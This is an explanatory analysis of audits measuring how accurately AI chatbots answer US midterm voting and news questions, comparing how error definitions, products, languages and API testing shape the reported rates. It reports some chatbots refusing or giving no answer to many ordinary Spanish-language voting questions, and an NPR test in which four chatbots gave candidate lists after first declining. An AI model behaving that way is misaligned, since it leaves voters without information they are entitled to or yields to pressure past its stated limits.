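In October 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported results from a study of AI answers about the US midterm elections. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the study. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for. They had collected 151,872 answers from seven products, but the main error rate comes from an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% of which were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The announcement doesn't specify the size of that sample, who marked it or how many times each question was asked.

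De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, with advice from election officials, and five leading questions based on disputed claims. They asked six models every question in English and Spanish. Their figure of 29% covers only the 900 English answers to ordinary questions. They chose the states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes these questions harder than a random national sample.

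The third audit covered news in general. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Radiodays Europe reports that they used 30 core questions and that journalists reviewed every answer. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, lists the criteria as accuracy, sourcing, context, appropriate editorializing and separating fact from opinion. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

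If each of the 22 broadcasters had asked each product every core question once, they would have collected 2,640 answers. The EBU (2025) counted a little over 3,000, so the broadcasters probably did not repeat their questions much.

| | Gardner | de la Fuente and colleagues | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Google autocomplete | Researchers, advised by election officials | 30 core news questions |
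| Tested | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Runs per question | Not given | One | Probably one per broadcaster |
| What the main figure counts | Outdated or inaccurate facts | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answers | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing |
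| Main figure | 13.9% | 29% | 45% |
| Factual errors and outdated information | 13.9% | 12% | 20% |

The similarity between 13.9% and 12% is partly a coincidence, since the two election audits used different questions and mostly different products. The 20% figure is for major accuracy problems in answers about news, from products now more than a year old.

### How the definition changes the error rate

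The 29% and 45% figures are higher than the 13.9% figure mostly because the researchers counted different things. In the EBU audit, 45% of answers had a significant issue, but 20% had major accuracy issues. So at least 25% of answers, more than half of the 45%, had some other significant issue but no major inaccuracy. Serious sourcing problems were the most common issue, affecting 31% of answers. A missing or misleading source makes an answer hard to check, but the answer itself may be right.

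The 29% in the ISD audit includes 16% of answers that were correct but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline. One example is Utah's rule that voters write four digits from an ID on their mail ballot. A ballot without the digits can still count in 2026 if the signature matches. Of the 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. Whether the other five contain an error depends on how much a complete answer has to include.

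There is also no standard for deciding which answers "could mislead a voter". Gardner reports that 5.9% of the answers about voting could do so, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline, while 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues described all of their outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as potentially misleading. Comparing 5.9% with 12% might suggest that chatbots were twice as dangerous in the ISD test, although the rates of outdated and inaccurate answers were almost the same.

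The definition of failure made an even larger difference in a study by the company Forum AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error.

Long answers also have more chances to fail. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with one statement is wrong 2% of the time. An answer with ten contains at least one error 18% of the time, and an answer with 20 does 33% of the time. The share of answers with at least one error can therefore be high even if the chatbot gets nearly every fact right. This is one reason the EBU's figures look so much worse than those from the Stanford news test, where a system only had to choose one of five options. Similarly,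 in the AI Overviews test, far fewer overviews were fully supported by their sources than were correct.

News reports can widen the disagreement by picking different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, Time, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which appears to be ISD's 29%. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent". That is the worst result in the review, so it isn't comparable with another study's average.

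### Differences that come from the chatbots

Chatbots differ widely even within one study, where the definition of an error stays the same. In the ISD test, accurate and complete answers in English ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. That 28-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between ISD's strict and broad error rates. Meta's result is less comparable than the others because the researchers collected it by hand, but Grok 4.3 scored only 66% when tested through the same channel as GPT-5.5.

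The IFPG study had a similar spread. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The overall rate was 13.9%, so if all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The average therefore depends heavily on which products the researchers included. Both election audits put ChatGPT well ahead of Claude despite using different questions and definitions, so that order is unlikely to be a result of how one study marked the answers.

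Gemini's results depended much more on the test. In the EBU audit, 76% of its answers had significant issues, largely because of poor sourcing, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. If each product gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so Gemini raised the overall rate by about ten points. Yet Gemini came second of six in the ISD test. By then Google had released newer models, and ISD did not count weak sourcing as an error. The two audits are not enough to tell how much each of these differences contributed to the change.

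Some errors depend more on the question than on the chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots how Arizona voters can fix a signature that officials cannot verify. Every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days instead of the 2026 deadline of five calendar days. No model was accurate and complete on more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and the best and worst scores were only 23 points apart. The researchers suspect that current information was hard to find. On the Ohio questions, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. This wider gap suggests that the information was available and that some models used it much better than others.

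Chatbots also did worse in Spanish than in English. In the ISD test, the share of answers that were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate was 29% in English and 45% in Spanish, and most of the difference came from incomplete answers. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A study that counts only wrong statements would miss this problem, because a chatbot that declines to answer makes no factual error.

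### Does testing through an API count?

Companies often object that testers did not use the product their customers use. Many researchers collect answers through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. This is much faster than typing questions into a chat window, but the company may use a different system prompt or different safeguards for the API.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, Anthropic objected to the IFPG study because part of the research was done through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Publishing both sets of answers would let others check. ISD's researchers acknowledged the same weakness in their own study, which tested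 five of its six models through an API.

The objection that tests don't match how people normally use chatbots is an old one, and there is some evidence for it. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on a workshop whose participants rated more than half of five models' answers about elections as inaccurate. Meta called the results "meaningless" for this reason. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a later check of a handful of questions on the consumer products. Meta AI and Gemini avoided the errors their models had made through the API, but by giving stock answers. Meta AI, for example, sent users to a government website.

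Under SimpleQA's measure of accuracy, those stock answers would count as declined, so Meta's score would not improve. But its rate of wrong answers would fall, which matters a great deal to a voter. Whether the API made the test unfair therefore depends on whether the tester claims to measure accuracy or the rate of wrong answers. Independent researchers also want better access. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, argues that API access alone does not allow fully realistic tests.

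OpenAI objected instead that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, often by saying that they were in a hurry. All five declined at first, but four later gave lists of candidates to some of the simulated voters. The objection is reasonable for that test, but it has little bearing on IFPG's error rates, which came from ordinary search questions.

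Companies' own tests can also measure something other than accuracy. Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterms and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 95% of the time. In the ISD test, the same model could search the web but gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the English voter questions.
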